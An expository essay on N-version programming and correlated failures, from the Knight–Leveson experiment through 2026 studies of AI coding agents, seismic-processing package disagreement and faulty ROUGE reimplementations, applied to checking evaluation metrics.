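The same model explains why majority votes can be less reliable than expected. Eckhardt and Lee chose one plausible distribution of difficulty, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, and asked how many versions a voting system would need to fail less than once in a billion inputs. Five would be enough if versions failed independently, but under the model the system would need 17. On an input that more than half of programmers get wrong, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong.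 So if three implementations of a metric agree against a fourth, the fourth may still be correct.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programmers who have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the probability that a program written with method A and one written with method B both fail is

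P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if one tends to succeed where the other fails. Suppose method B has the opposite weakness to method A, so that 50% of its graders misread plain numbers and 10% misread numbers with commas. Each method still fails on 30% of the answers on average, but the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% for either kind of answer, below the 9% expected if the failures were independent.

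A negative correlation between the failures of different programs is possible but hard to arrange. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that the correlation calculated from the Knight–Leveson data was positive. They mention a negative correlation in another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but call that case rather contrived. They still expect using different methods to help, as long as the methods are about equally good. If one method produces far worse programs, a pair written with different methods could be less reliable than two programs written with the better method.

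Neither model can predict how a particular pair of programs will behave. Measuring θ(x) would require many separately written programs, and someone with only two can only observe how those two behave. Even so, the theory gives a reimplementer a reason to use a different language, library or algorithm wherever the specification allows. Two metrics that call the same library to split text into words will share any mistake in that library, even if their programmers worked separately.

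### The dispute with Avizienis

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticized the experiment in several publications. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the objections one by one.

Avizienis mainly objected that the experiment had tested a "casual programming process" and not N-version programming as UCLA practised it. He predicted that rigorous methods would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed UCLA's own published definition, which was to write several versions independently. Their versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one of Kelly's UCLA experiments, though they conceded that Kelly's inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. The UCLA experiments had also used students.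 In the Knight–Leveson experiment, one programmer with over ten years of professional experience produced faults that correlated with those of a student with no professional experience.

Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures would not have been enough for such software, but said the students had already tested their own programs and the 200 cases only confirmed that a version was fit for the experiment. They also doubted that more testing would have changed the result. In a later study with eight versions, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures. Testers probably overlook the same cases as programmers.

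The critics also pointed to a UCLA study, run with the company Honeywell, in which six teams used six programming languages. The study found 82 faults before acceptance, with only one identical pair among them. Knight and Leveson objected that counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together, and that they could find no test of independence in the UCLA papers. They also argued that UCLA had made the programs alike from the start. Its specification ran to 64 pages, compared with six for theirs, and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results. Anyone specifying a metric faces the same dilemma, because a detailed specification prevents disagreements over ambiguous points but also spreads its mistakes to every version.

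Joseph's objection to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure is stronger when the versions are used as a check. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever a majority of versions failed, even in different ways. They replied that an aircraft needs a correct output, so giving none is also a failure. That is right for a flight-control system. But a researcher comparing two implementations of a metric can stop and investigate when they disagree, so the check still works when both answers are wrong but different.

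Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues (1991) provided better evidence in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports an experiment on 20 versions of an aerospace program that sixty programmers from four universities had developed and certified. According to Knight and Leveson, the programmers used a method close to UCLA's, and the researchers, including Kelly, again found that failures were not independent. This finding weakens conjectures about what a stricter process would have achieved.

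A later experiment was more favourable to N-version programming. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, had 34 teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong write the same aerospace program from a corrected specification. In 100,000 random tests, 30 of the versions never failed. The other four produced 57 coincident failures, all involving version 34, whose programmers had hard-coded some results to pass particular tests. Multiplying the published failure rates gives about 63 expected coincident failures if the versions failed independently, so the total does not show the large excess that Knight and Leveson found. However, one pair failed together 25 times, compared with about eight expected under independence. With only four faulty programs, the experiment is weak evidence about programmers in general.

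Knight and Leveson claimed less than their critics and many later readers supposed. They wrote that independence did not hold for the one problem they tested, and that the result might or might not extend to others. They did not say that N-version programming fails to improve reliability.

### Several ordinary versions or one good one

The published counts show that voting improved reliability in their experiment. The 27 versions form 2,925 possible groups of three. In an average group, two or more versions failed together on about 37 inputs in a million, while an average single version failed on 702. That is a 19-fold improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the versions had failed independently. Reliability again varied widely around the average, and some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

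Les Hatton argued in 1997 that an improvement of this size was enough to justify N-version programming. He maintained that a project with enough money for three versions would gain more from voting among ordinary programs than from using the best available methods to write a single one. He also expected the advantage of voting to grow as the individual versions got better.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini tested the second claim in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000). To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst versions from the Knight–Leveson data one at a time and recalculated the advantage of voting. The advantage first fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after four removals, then rose as high as 92-fold after 15. They took the overall trend as support for Hatton. Part of the original advantage evidently came from protection against version 22, because removing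 that version halved the average failure rate of single versions but reduced the failure rate of the voting groups by only 14%.

The NASA data suggested the opposite. Each version had to work under six conditions, which differed in how many sensors had failed. Voting reduced failures only about twofold under the condition in which single versions were most reliable, but 12-fold and 64-fold under the two conditions in which they were least reliable. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They conclude that the advantage could grow or shrink as programs improve, so Hatton's general recommendation was unsafe. Littlewood and Rushby, in *Reasoning about the Reliability*, also find ample evidence that diverse programs help on average, but very little evidence of how much.

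The other objection was cost. In 2001, Lui Sha asked whether a project with limited time should put all its effort into one program or divide it among three that vote. His answer, according to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), was almost always the single program. His argument applies less well to checking a metric, because an evaluation team can discard the second implementation once the two programs agree or someone has explained the differences, rather than keep it running for decades as in an aircraft. Extra versions have also become much cheaper to write. AI models can now produce them, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. In 2026, researchers repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI coding agents in place of students.

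## The same experiment with AI coding agents in 2026

In one 2026 test, an AI agent wrote a first attempt at all the metrics of a medical benchmark in nine minutes. But AI models learn from much of the same public code, so a second program written by AI may repeat the mistakes of the first.

### Forty-eight programs from AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with 23 models across five AI coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each model had to write the missile-interceptor program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 combinations. The agents received the same specification, sample inputs and comparison function as the students, plus a short note on file formats, but no suggested algorithm.

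Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Twelve of the others never produced the required file, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong output. On the million random inputs that followed, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, compared with six of the 27 student programs in 1986. The AI programs averaged 387.44 failures each, and the student programs averaged 702. Shape of Code notes that later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the first one, so the difference may be due more to the students' high error rate than to the AI agents' ability.

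The failures were again far from independent. Knight and Leveson's formula predicts that, if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed together on 115.36 inputs. They did so on 429, which is 3.7 times the expected number. The ratio was about ten in 1986, but the drop does not show that the AI programs were more independent than the students', because one very bad program raised the expected number. It failed 10,469 times, and its chance coincidences with the others make up about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Within each language the excess is much larger. The formula predicts 24 joint failures for Python, five for Rust and three for Pascal, and each language had 419.

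The same number appears three times because it counts the same inputs each time. Ron and colleagues report 121 pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs. Sixteen programs with identical failures form 120 of those pairs, and two other programs form the remaining pair. Together with the other published counts, this implies that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and that 16 of them failed on nothing else. Of those 16, eight were in Rust, four in Python and four in Pascal.

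### The wrong circle

Most of these failures came from conditions 9 and 14 of the specification, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that encloses all three points. Many agents instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same if no angle of the triangle exceeds 90°, but otherwise the circumcircle is larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

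Programs written in different languages often shared a mistake because it lay in the choice of method, which is the same in Rust as in Pascal. In 146 pairs of programs in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the coding tool, and usually the model's vendor with it, helped little more. Of the 158 pairs from different tools in which both programs failed at least once, 87 had identical failures. Ron and colleagues name overlapping training data as one possible reason.

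Programs with identical failures can still have different code. Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) reran some programs from a slightly different set of the study's data. A Rust program by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Pascal program by OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex had both failed 421 times on the original inputs. Their failure totals differed by one or two on four of five new sets of a million inputs, so the two mistakes were evidently similar but not identical.

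Ron and colleagues are inconsistent about the cause. Their introduction attributes most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their fault analysis supports this only for conditions 3 and 10, where the specification leaves open which of two angles to compare. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it does with the comparison function that the agents had to use. The analysis attributes most of the other faults to errors in coding or geometry, such as measuring the distance to a line segment when the specification asks for the distance to an infinite line. The circle conditions are difficult but not ambiguous. The detailed fault analysis is better evidence than the introduction, so clearer wording would have prevented only some of the shared failures. Shape of Code remarks that people often suspect the common specification in such experiments, but its writer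 knows of no published study that tests the idea.

### Reliable programs that check each other badly

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took each group's majority output. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 to 130.99, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

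Voting helped mostly by overruling the one very bad program. An average single program had 387 failures, about 157 of which came from the 419 shared failures. After voting, 131 failures remained, nearly all of them from the shared ones. In 5,406 of the groups, at least two of the three programs had the shared mistake, so the majority was wrong.

How well a second program checks an evaluation depends mostly on how often it fails where the first one did. Suppose the original is one of the 16 programs that failed only on the 419 inputs. Of the other 47 programs, 30 would have exposed all its failures and 17 would have repeated them all. Averaged over all pairs and all failures, the second program also failed about 15% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the student programs. The AI programs were therefore worse checks on each other than the students' programs were, even though they were more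 reliable. This result depends on one mistake in one specification, and each combination ran only once, so another experiment could easily give a very different percentage.

### Does it help to change the model?

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a much broader experiment, with 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three kinds of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and measured how much of the theoretical benefit of voting the remaining programs achieved. Suppose a single program passes every test for a problem 88% of the time, and three independent programs would do so 93% of the time by voting. If three real programs reach 90%, they gain two of the five possible percentage points, or 0.4 of the possible gain.

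In the study, groups of three programs achieved 0.43 of the possible gain and groups of five achieved 0.44. Groups written by a single model did much worse, at 0.27 and 0.24 respectively. Programming language and prompt mattered less. Groups of three achieved 0.37 in a single language and 0.44 in different languages, while varying the prompt raised the figure only from 0.41 to 0.44. One of the prompts explicitly asked for an unconventional solution, so telling an agent to do things differently is evidently much less effective than using a different model.

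Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They used the overall size of a grid and ignored how the values were arranged on it.

Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary inputs. This weakens the case for testing two metrics on edge cases, but there is still some reason to do so because ordinary inputs may not trigger a fault at all.

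No pair of models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, had a reliability of 0.98 alone and 0.97 in the strongest combination. This is a good reason not to use voting, but it matters less when reimplementation is used as a check. Most of the models were small or old. Nogueira and colleagues argue that clearly specified contest problems are a best case for independence, because real software adds ambiguity. But they also found that the stronger models had more distinctive failures, so today's leading models might do better than these figures suggest.

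### One human program and one AI program

A human programmer may be a more useful partner for an AI model than another model. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) had 14 models solve three contest problems to which people had submitted thousands of solutions before AI coding became common. They counted a pair of programs as failing only if both failed on the same test, and divided the failure rate of single programs by that of pairs. A factor of 100 means that when one program fails, the other also fails 1% of the time.

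For Factovisors, a problem about whether one number divides the factorial of another, they removed the worst programs until the average failure rate was one in 100,000. Adding a second program then cut the failure rate by a factor of 119 when AI wrote both programs, 212 when humans wrote both, and 407 when each wrote one. The second program therefore repeated about 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.2% of the first one's failures. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been 100,000, so even the mixed pairs shared many more failures than chance would produce.

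The mixed pairs did well because human and AI programs tended to fail on different inputs. Another problem gives two numbers and asks about every number between them. On 3,725 of its 5,000 tests, the human programs failed about 43% of the time and those from commercial models about 2.5%. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 tests, so many people probably forgot that the range could run backwards. In the third problem, the AI programs did badly on almost every test, apparently because they got the output format wrong. Most human programs did not have this error.

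Some of the study's other numbers need caution. Pairing human-written programs with programs from weak open models gave a factor of 2.9 million for one problem. Almeida and colleagues call this figure deceptive because nearly all the reliability came from the human program. They also report very large gains from pairing AI programs in different languages, which the other two studies do not report. At such low failure rates, one remaining fault can determine the result.

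The human programs also date from before AI assistance. Someone who writes an evaluation harness today will probably use a model for part of the work, so a pair of one human-written and one AI-written harness will then be less mixed than it looks. Campos (2026), a co-author of both July studies, lists using more realistic problems as a next step.

### Metrics rebuilt from a paper

The most direct test concerns evaluation code itself. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco et al., 2026) proposes a machine-readable file format for describing an evaluation's data, outputs and metrics. To test the format, the researchers had AI agents rebuild the evaluations in five recent benchmark papers. One set of agents worked from the paper, and another worked from a file in the new format that an agent had extracted from the paper. Both sets received the name and settings of the model to test and could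 download the dataset. The researchers monitored web access so that no agent could fetch the original code, and allowed at most three prompts of human guidance. Experts then checked each metric.

For four of the papers, every metric was correct under both conditions. The exception was NOVA, a benchmark in which a model has to locate an anomaly in a brain scan, describe the image and suggest diagnoses. Working from the paper, an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 7 of 14 metrics right. It made these errors in the other seven:

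| Metric | Paper's definition, according to the reviewers | Agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy (ACC50) | Classification accuracy | Jaccard index |
| Average precision at 30% overlap | Average precision | F1 score |
| False negative rate | Overlap threshold of 0.3 | Threshold of 0.5 |
| F1 for clinical terms and for scan types (two metrics) | Keywords compared image by image | Keywords pooled over all images |
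| Top-1 and top-5 diagnosis (two metrics) | GPT-4o judges whether diagnoses match | Gemini judges |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. The Jaccard index is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, false alarms and misses, so it leaves out the cases where the model correctly reported nothing. With 20 correct detections, 10 false alarms, 10 misses and 60 correct reports of nothing, accuracy is 80% and the Jaccard index is 50%.

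Pooling the keywords can hide complete failure. If one scan shows a tumour and another a haemorrhage, and the model swaps the two, it gets both images wrong, but the pooled lists still match perfectly. For scan types, the agent's version gave 92.1%, compared with the published 59.8%.

However, closeness to the published score was a poor guide to whether the code was right. The faulty ACC50 was 8.52%, close to the published 8.83%, while an F1 score that the experts accepted as correct was 89.1%, against a published 5.3%. The agents tested a newer model than the original paper did, but this can hardly explain an 84-point gap. Benjelloun and colleagues suggest that the original script may contain errors or that the paper may be open to different readings. The same could be true of ACC50. If an evaluation does not count correct reports that nothing was found, accuracy equals the Jaccard index.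 The original paper may have calculated ACC50 that way, but checking this would require its code.

The agent that worked from the structured file did better on NOVA. After two human prompts, it had 12 of 14 metrics right by the paper's count, although the text lists three as faulty (ACC50 and the two keyword scores). It made the same mistakes on those three as the first agent, so comparing the two rebuilds could have exposed only four of the first agent's seven errors. Both agents ran on the same model, the least independent arrangement in the study by Nogueira and colleagues.

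The perfect results for the other papers also need qualification, because the agents wrote correct metrics only after people had filled gaps in the specifications. SAGE-Eval, a safety benchmark, omitted the examples that its AI judge needed, which were available only in the authors' code. For MedSG-Bench, which uses medical images, someone had to supply missing settings from the authors' script.

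Scores could still differ when the metrics were correct. For CoRe, a test of reasoning about code, the agent with the paper applied the paper's cap of 2,048 tokens per reply, a setting that was missing from the structured file. With the cap, 15 of 489 replies were invalid, probably because the model's hidden reasoning used up the tokens, and the F1 score was 80.2%. Without the cap, the score was 94.6%, closer to the published 92.5%.

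### Keeping the second agent separate

Like a human team, an agent may copy the assumptions in work it has read. One precaution is to have a separate agent write the tests in a fresh session. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) planted 46 faults in three small software services and found that this verifier's tests detected more of them than tests by the agent that built each service. Using a verifier from another AI company brought no further improvement.

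This finding is compatible with the evidence for changing the model, because the two studies measured different things. The builders' programs were correct until the researchers planted the faults, so the experiment tested how thorough each agent's tests were. It could not show whether a builder and a verifier from the same company would misunderstand a specification in the same way. Starting a fresh session takes little effort and is worth doing in any case, but the other studies still support using a different model, and a human author where possible.

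Using separate sessions and models does not provide an independent check on anything that both programs import. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue whose two checking programs used the same file of status codes, so they could not disagree about a code. The errors came to light only when someone went back to the catalogue's own definitions. Two evaluation harnesses have the same weakness if the second agent imports the first one's answer parser. The researchers told the NOVA agent to use standard libraries, which corrected several of its metrics but also made it depend on code that other harnesses share.

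## Nine seismic packages that disagreed

Knight and Leveson used a trusted "gold" program to identify which student programs were wrong. People who write a new evaluation metric seldom have such a program. Oil companies have a similar problem when they use sound echoes to map the rock beneath the sea, because nobody can inspect the buried rock to check the software's map.

In the early 1990s Les Hatton and Andy Roberts of Enterprise Oil gave the same survey data to nine commercial packages that draw such maps. In *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (1994), they call it the largest N-version experiment they know of. They did not have to commission any programs, because the seismic industry had already written them. Scientists usually share code, but seismic companies compete and keep theirs secret, so over 20 years they had separately built about 15 large packages, all in Fortran and all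 based on the same or similar published mathematics.

### One survey, nine packages

A survey ship sends out sound and records the echoes with many sensors. Each recording, called a trace, is a long series of amplitudes. Noise in the raw data is usually at least as strong as the signal, so a package puts the data through about 30 mathematical processes, each working on the output of the one before.

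*The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes the comparison. All the data went through 14 processes that used published algorithms, in the same order. Another 20 processes contained each company's own refinements, so they ran as side branches on part of the data. The experimenters compared the packages' outputs after every process. A 46-page document specified the sequence and the exact value of every setting a user could change, and the experimenters checked that each company had followed it. A typical package had about 750,000 lines of code, of which the test probably exercised about 150,000.

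To measure disagreement, the experimenters scaled the amplitudes so that the largest was 1. They then measured the distance of each package's value from the mean across all the packages, and averaged these distances over the data. For example, if three packages gave values of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60 at one point, the mean would be 0.54, the distances would be 0.04, 0.02 and 0.06, and the average distance would be 0.04, or 4%. On the real data, differences became obvious to the eye at about 5%. The experimenters trimmed extreme values so that a few outliers would not dominate the result, and several other formulas gave the same general pattern. They also wrote the comparison software twice, since a fault in it could have made the packages seem to disagree.

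### From six significant figures to one

By the first comparison point, the packages had only read the data from tape and converted it to their own number format. Their results agreed to within about 0.001%, apart from subtle errors in two packages that their developers later confirmed. 32-bit arithmetic, which has roughly six significant figures, allows no closer agreement.

The spread had reached about 8% by the fourth point. It jumped to between 30% and 100% between the sixth and tenth points, where the processing is computationally intensive. A stage that condensed the data then reduced the spread to around 20%, because the data contain many overlapping measurements of the same rock. The spread was back at around 100% by the fourteenth point, where a geologist starts to interpret the picture. Not every company supplied results for every stage, and only four did for the twelfth.

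Hatton and Roberts summarise the growth as about 1% in average difference for every 4,000 lines of code. A process takes about 5,000 lines on average, so the 14 published processes would total about 70,000 lines and produce an average difference of 17% or 18%, leaving roughly one significant figure in the results. Disagreement rose steeply at some stages and fell at another, so the rate describes only these packages and is not a sound basis for predicting another program's error from its length.

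The differences were large enough to affect where a company would drill. Experienced geoscientists from companies outside the study confirmed that the nine pictures could lead to different conclusions about where oil or gas lay. Hatton estimates that drilling a well in the wrong place costs $20 million.

All nine pictures looked like plausible geology, which made the errors hard to notice. Hatton, in *High-Integrity Software, Computation and the Scientific Method*, argues that subtly wrong results are more dangerous in science than crashes or absurd results, such as a telephone bill for $218 trillion, because those alert the user. An evaluation team would probably investigate a score of 0% for a leading model, but might well publish 67% when the correct score was 72%.

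### Errors that averaging does not remove

Hatton and Roberts found it even worse that the disagreement was "nonrandom". If the nine packages had random, independent errors of typically 0.09, their average would have a typical error of only 0.03, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of packages. But suppose four packages are 0.09 too high wherever the rock has a certain structure, and the other five are right. The average would then be 0.04 too high at every such place, and surveying more rock of the same kind would not reduce that error.

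The disagreement tended to follow the underlying data. The packages' results formed distinct groups with outliers, rather than a bell curve around a central value. No single package caused the disagreement. Package 7 did poorly throughout, but package 6 deteriorated from the seventh point onwards, and packages 1 and 2 improved after a poor start. An oil company could not have solved the problem by dropping the worst package or by trusting the one that had done best so far.

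In *How Reliable is Scientific Software?*, Wilson (2021) takes "nonrandom" to mean that programmers working on different packages made similar mistakes. The groups are compatible with that reading, but Hatton was describing where in the data the differences occurred. A fault in one package can produce errors that depend on the data even if no other package shares it. The study therefore does not show how often packages shared faults, which Knight and Leveson did measure.

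The packages' errors followed the data, so a geologist could mistake them for real features of the rock. Hatton, in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, therefore considers them more likely to mislead than random errors, which would have looked like noise. A grader that misreads numbers with commas also makes nonrandom errors, because it penalises whichever model writes commas. Running it on 10,000 questions instead of 500 would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the score.

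### What the developers found

Some differences were plainly mistakes. Throughout the data, traces from different packages were out of step by one or two time samples, a sign that a programmer had started counting at the wrong place in a list. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a literature review, attributes the packages' loss of precision to such faults. But the experimenters corrected for these shifts before measuring the disagreement, so the shifts themselves cannot explain the published figures.

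The experimenters also reported obvious discrepancies to the developers several times, with different packages. Each time the developers found a fault, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. The faults had been in the packages for some time, even though every company had a recognisable quality system and a written testing policy.

This is the best evidence in the study because it shows cause and effect. But it covers only "several" discrepancies, and the experimenters chose obvious ones, which were probably the most likely to come from a fault. Hatton later wrote that every correction brought the packages closer together. Neither that account nor the 1997 one gives a figure for how much of the total disagreement the corrections removed.

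### Were faults the whole cause?

The evidence suggests that software faults caused some of the disagreement, and probably much of it. It does not support Hatton's stronger claim, in *High-Integrity Software*, that the differences were "entirely due to software faults". The other main possible causes are computer arithmetic and ambiguity in the algorithms.

Hatton's case against arithmetic rests on a comparison with other sources of disagreement:

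| What varied | Significant figures of agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the limit of 32-bit arithmetic) | 6 |
| The computer and compiler, with one package | 4 |
| The version of one package, as developers kept improving it | 1–2 |
| The package, computer and compiler | 1 |

One package lost two significant figures when it was moved to different computers, so differences between computers are unlikely to explain the loss of five. But a package still uses the same method when it runs on another computer. Two packages may use different methods, or add the same numbers in a different order, and that can change the result even if neither contains a mistake. With six significant figures, for example, 100,000 + 0.4 rounds to 100,000, so a program that adds 0.4 to 100,000 ten times ends with 100,000. A program that first adds up the ten small numbers gets 100,004. Seismic processing also involves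 ill-conditioned systems of equations, in which tiny changes in the input can greatly change the answer. Hatton's comparison does not rule out differences in method or order of addition as a source of the disagreement.

Discrepancies caused by arithmetic are not always easy to separate from those caused by faults either. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) describes a signal-processing package of more than 70,000 lines. In some parts of the data, its results on two computers agreed to only two decimal places, when Hatton expected about four. He and a colleague spent about three months, on and off, tracing the problem to one line, which tested whether two decimal numbers were exactly equal. The computers handled that comparison slightly differently, so arithmetic triggered the discrepancy, but the fault was the programmer's reliance on exact equality.

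Some large numerical differences are harmless. *Experiences with Automated Build and Test for Geodynamics Simulation Codes* (2013) reports that Mineos, a program that simulates earthquake recordings, gave significantly different results on two platforms with identical settings. The largest relative difference came after the main wave had passed and the signal had faded almost to nothing, so it did not affect the scientific interpretation. The disagreement among the seismic packages was not harmless, because geoscientists could see it in the finished pictures.

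Ambiguity evidently adds a good deal of disagreement, since the 20 processes with proprietary refinements disagreed two to seven times as much as the 14 published ones. The published processes left much less room for interpretation, but even a published formula can leave the programmer to decide, for example, what happens at the edge of the data. A later study of software for mapping the seafloor suggests that such choices matter. According to Wilson, Malik, Schimel and colleagues (2019) compared five programs stage by stage and traced some of the differences to scientific assumptions and others to methods of calculation. Those programs already differed widely just after reading the raw data, the stage at which the seismic packages agreed almost perfectly.

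Hatton also had indirect evidence that faults were common. The seismic comparison was one of two T-experiments, named after the shape of the letter. It studied one industry closely (the upright), while the other experiment surveyed many (the crossbar). The survey used tools that check code for misuse of the programming language without running it, and covered about five million lines in 55 Fortran packages and 68 C packages. The Fortran code averaged one serious fault per 86 executable lines. At that rate, the part of each seismic package that the comparison exercised would have contained about 900 serious faults. The true number was probably lower, because seismic software did better than average in the survey.

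A fault counted as serious if it seemed likely to cause a failure at some point. In *Paper*, a short critique, Pipitone (2009) distrusts these ratings as subjective, although Hatton reports that independent observers agreed closely on them. Hatton also concedes he does not know how the fault rates in the survey relate to the disagreement between the seismic packages. The survey makes it plausible that faults caused most of the disagreement, but confirming this would have required tracing many more discrepancies to their source.

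### Comparing results without a known answer

Disagreement sets a minimum on the error. If two programs report a and b for a quantity whose true value is t, then

|a − t| + |b − t| ≥ |a − b|,

so at least one of them is wrong by at least half the gap. Suppose two implementations of a metric give 72% and 78% for the same graded outputs. At least one of them is then off by 3 points or more. The error has no corresponding maximum, because both could be far too high, and if the two programs agree, the minimum is zero. The argument also needs a single true value, which an ambiguous specification does not provide.

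Without the true value, nobody can calculate how often each package is wrong. In a thesis on combining separately written programs, van der Meulen calls real commercial software ideal for such experiments, but finds it hard to see how Hatton and Roberts's study or similar ones could show how much reliability a second program adds.

Comparing the packages after every process also helped locate the errors. The nine final pictures alone would have shown only that something was wrong somewhere in 150,000 lines of code, whereas a jump in disagreement between two comparison points narrowed the search to about 5,000. However, each package passed its own output to its next process, so the jump could have come from that process magnifying a small earlier difference. Giving every package the same input for the suspect process would show whether the process itself was at fault. Similarly, re-scoring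 the same outputs with two graders shows whether the graders themselves differ.

None of this identifies the correct package. Hatton writes that the results converged as developers corrected faults, but that nobody could say what they were converging to. Even drilling would not settle the question, because a drill disturbs the rock. Convergence can also mislead if developers investigate only the outliers, because they then overlook any fault that most of the packages share. Someone checking a metric can at least calculate the correct result by hand for a few small cases, including some on which all the implementations agree.

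## Seventeen packages for the ROUGE metric

Programmers who rewrite ROUGE, a common metric for machine-written summaries, can test their packages against the original program, whose output defines the correct score. The seismic companies had no correct map to test theirs against. Most of the ROUGE rewrites still gave different scores from the original, and researchers published the results for years.

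### How ROUGE scores a summary

ROUGE measures how much of its wording a summary shares with a reference, usually a summary of the same text by a person. Suppose the reference is "The shop sells fifty lamps" and a model writes "The shop was selling lamps in May". Three words match: "the", "shop" and "lamps". They make up 3/5 of the reference (the recall) and 3/7 of the model's sentence (the precision). ROUGE-1, the score for single words, usually combines the two as

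F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 50%.

ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. Only "the shop" matches, out of four pairs in the reference and six in the model's sentence, so ROUGE-2 is 20%. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that series is "the shop lamps", which gives 50% again.

Users can also switch on stemming, which reduces words to their stems. "Sells" and "selling" then both become "sell", so a fourth word matches and ROUGE-1 rises to 66.7%. Neither score is wrong, but scores computed with stemming aren't comparable to scores computed without it.

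Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004. The standard version of the original program, ROUGE-1.5.5, is written in Perl, while most AI researchers work in Python. The developer of *easy rouge*, a Python rewrite, complains that the Perl program needs its input in a fixed folder layout with an XML file, and that other software can only run it as a separate process. Some programmers responded with wrappers, which prepare the input, run the Perl program and read its output. Others reimplemented the whole metric.

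### Grusky's review of 2,834 papers

Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, searched about 100,000 machine-learning papers and found 2,834 that calculated ROUGE scores. Only 35% of them named the software and only 5% listed its settings. Grusky also examined 831 accompanying codebases, but even with the code, only 20% of the papers gave enough detail for someone else to repeat the evaluation.

Grusky then tested 17 packages, counting the wrapper and the rewrite separately in two packages that contain both. Each package scored about 13,000 summaries made up of the first three sentences of news articles, a baseline method called Lead-3. Each score should have matched that of ROUGE-1.5.5 exactly, but only the wrapper in SacreROUGE passed.

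Of the 999 papers that named their software, 755 (76%) named a faulty package. Grusky estimates that more than 2,000 papers used one, assuming that papers which didn't name their software used faulty packages just as often. Nobody can check this assumption.

A faulty package does not always produce a wrong score. One popular wrapper, which 125 papers named, always applies stemming, so its scores were right for anyone who wanted stemming. Grusky probably also missed some wrong scores by assuming that every paper which ran ROUGE-1.5.5 directly had correct ones, since some researchers probably fed it badly prepared text.

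### Where the errors came from

The table gives, for some of the packages, the percentage of summaries that each scored differently from ROUGE-1.5.5. It does not show how large the differences were. Several packages are called pyrouge, so Grusky adds initials to tell them apart.

| Package | Kind | Without stemming (ROUGE-1 / 2 / L) | With stemming (ROUGE-1 / 2 / L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SacreROUGE | Wrapper | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
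| BZ/pyrouge | Wrapper | 46 / 28 / 56 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| AJ/pyrouge | Wrapper | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| py-rouge | Rewrite | 4 / 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 / 4 |
| SacreROUGE | Rewrite | 0 / 0 / 97 | 0 / 0 / 98 |
| Google's rouge-score | Rewrite | 0 / 0 / 97 | 14 / 6 / 98 |
| sumeval | Rewrite | 98 / 97 / 100 | 98 / 97 / 100 |
| sumeval, keeping stopwords | Rewrite | 0 / 0 / 97 | 73 / 61 / 99 |
| easy-rouge | Rewrite | 98 / 97 / 100 | Not available |
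| Google's seq2seq | Rewrite | 98 / 97 / 100 | Not available |
| rouge | Rewrite | 98 / 96 / 100 | Not available |

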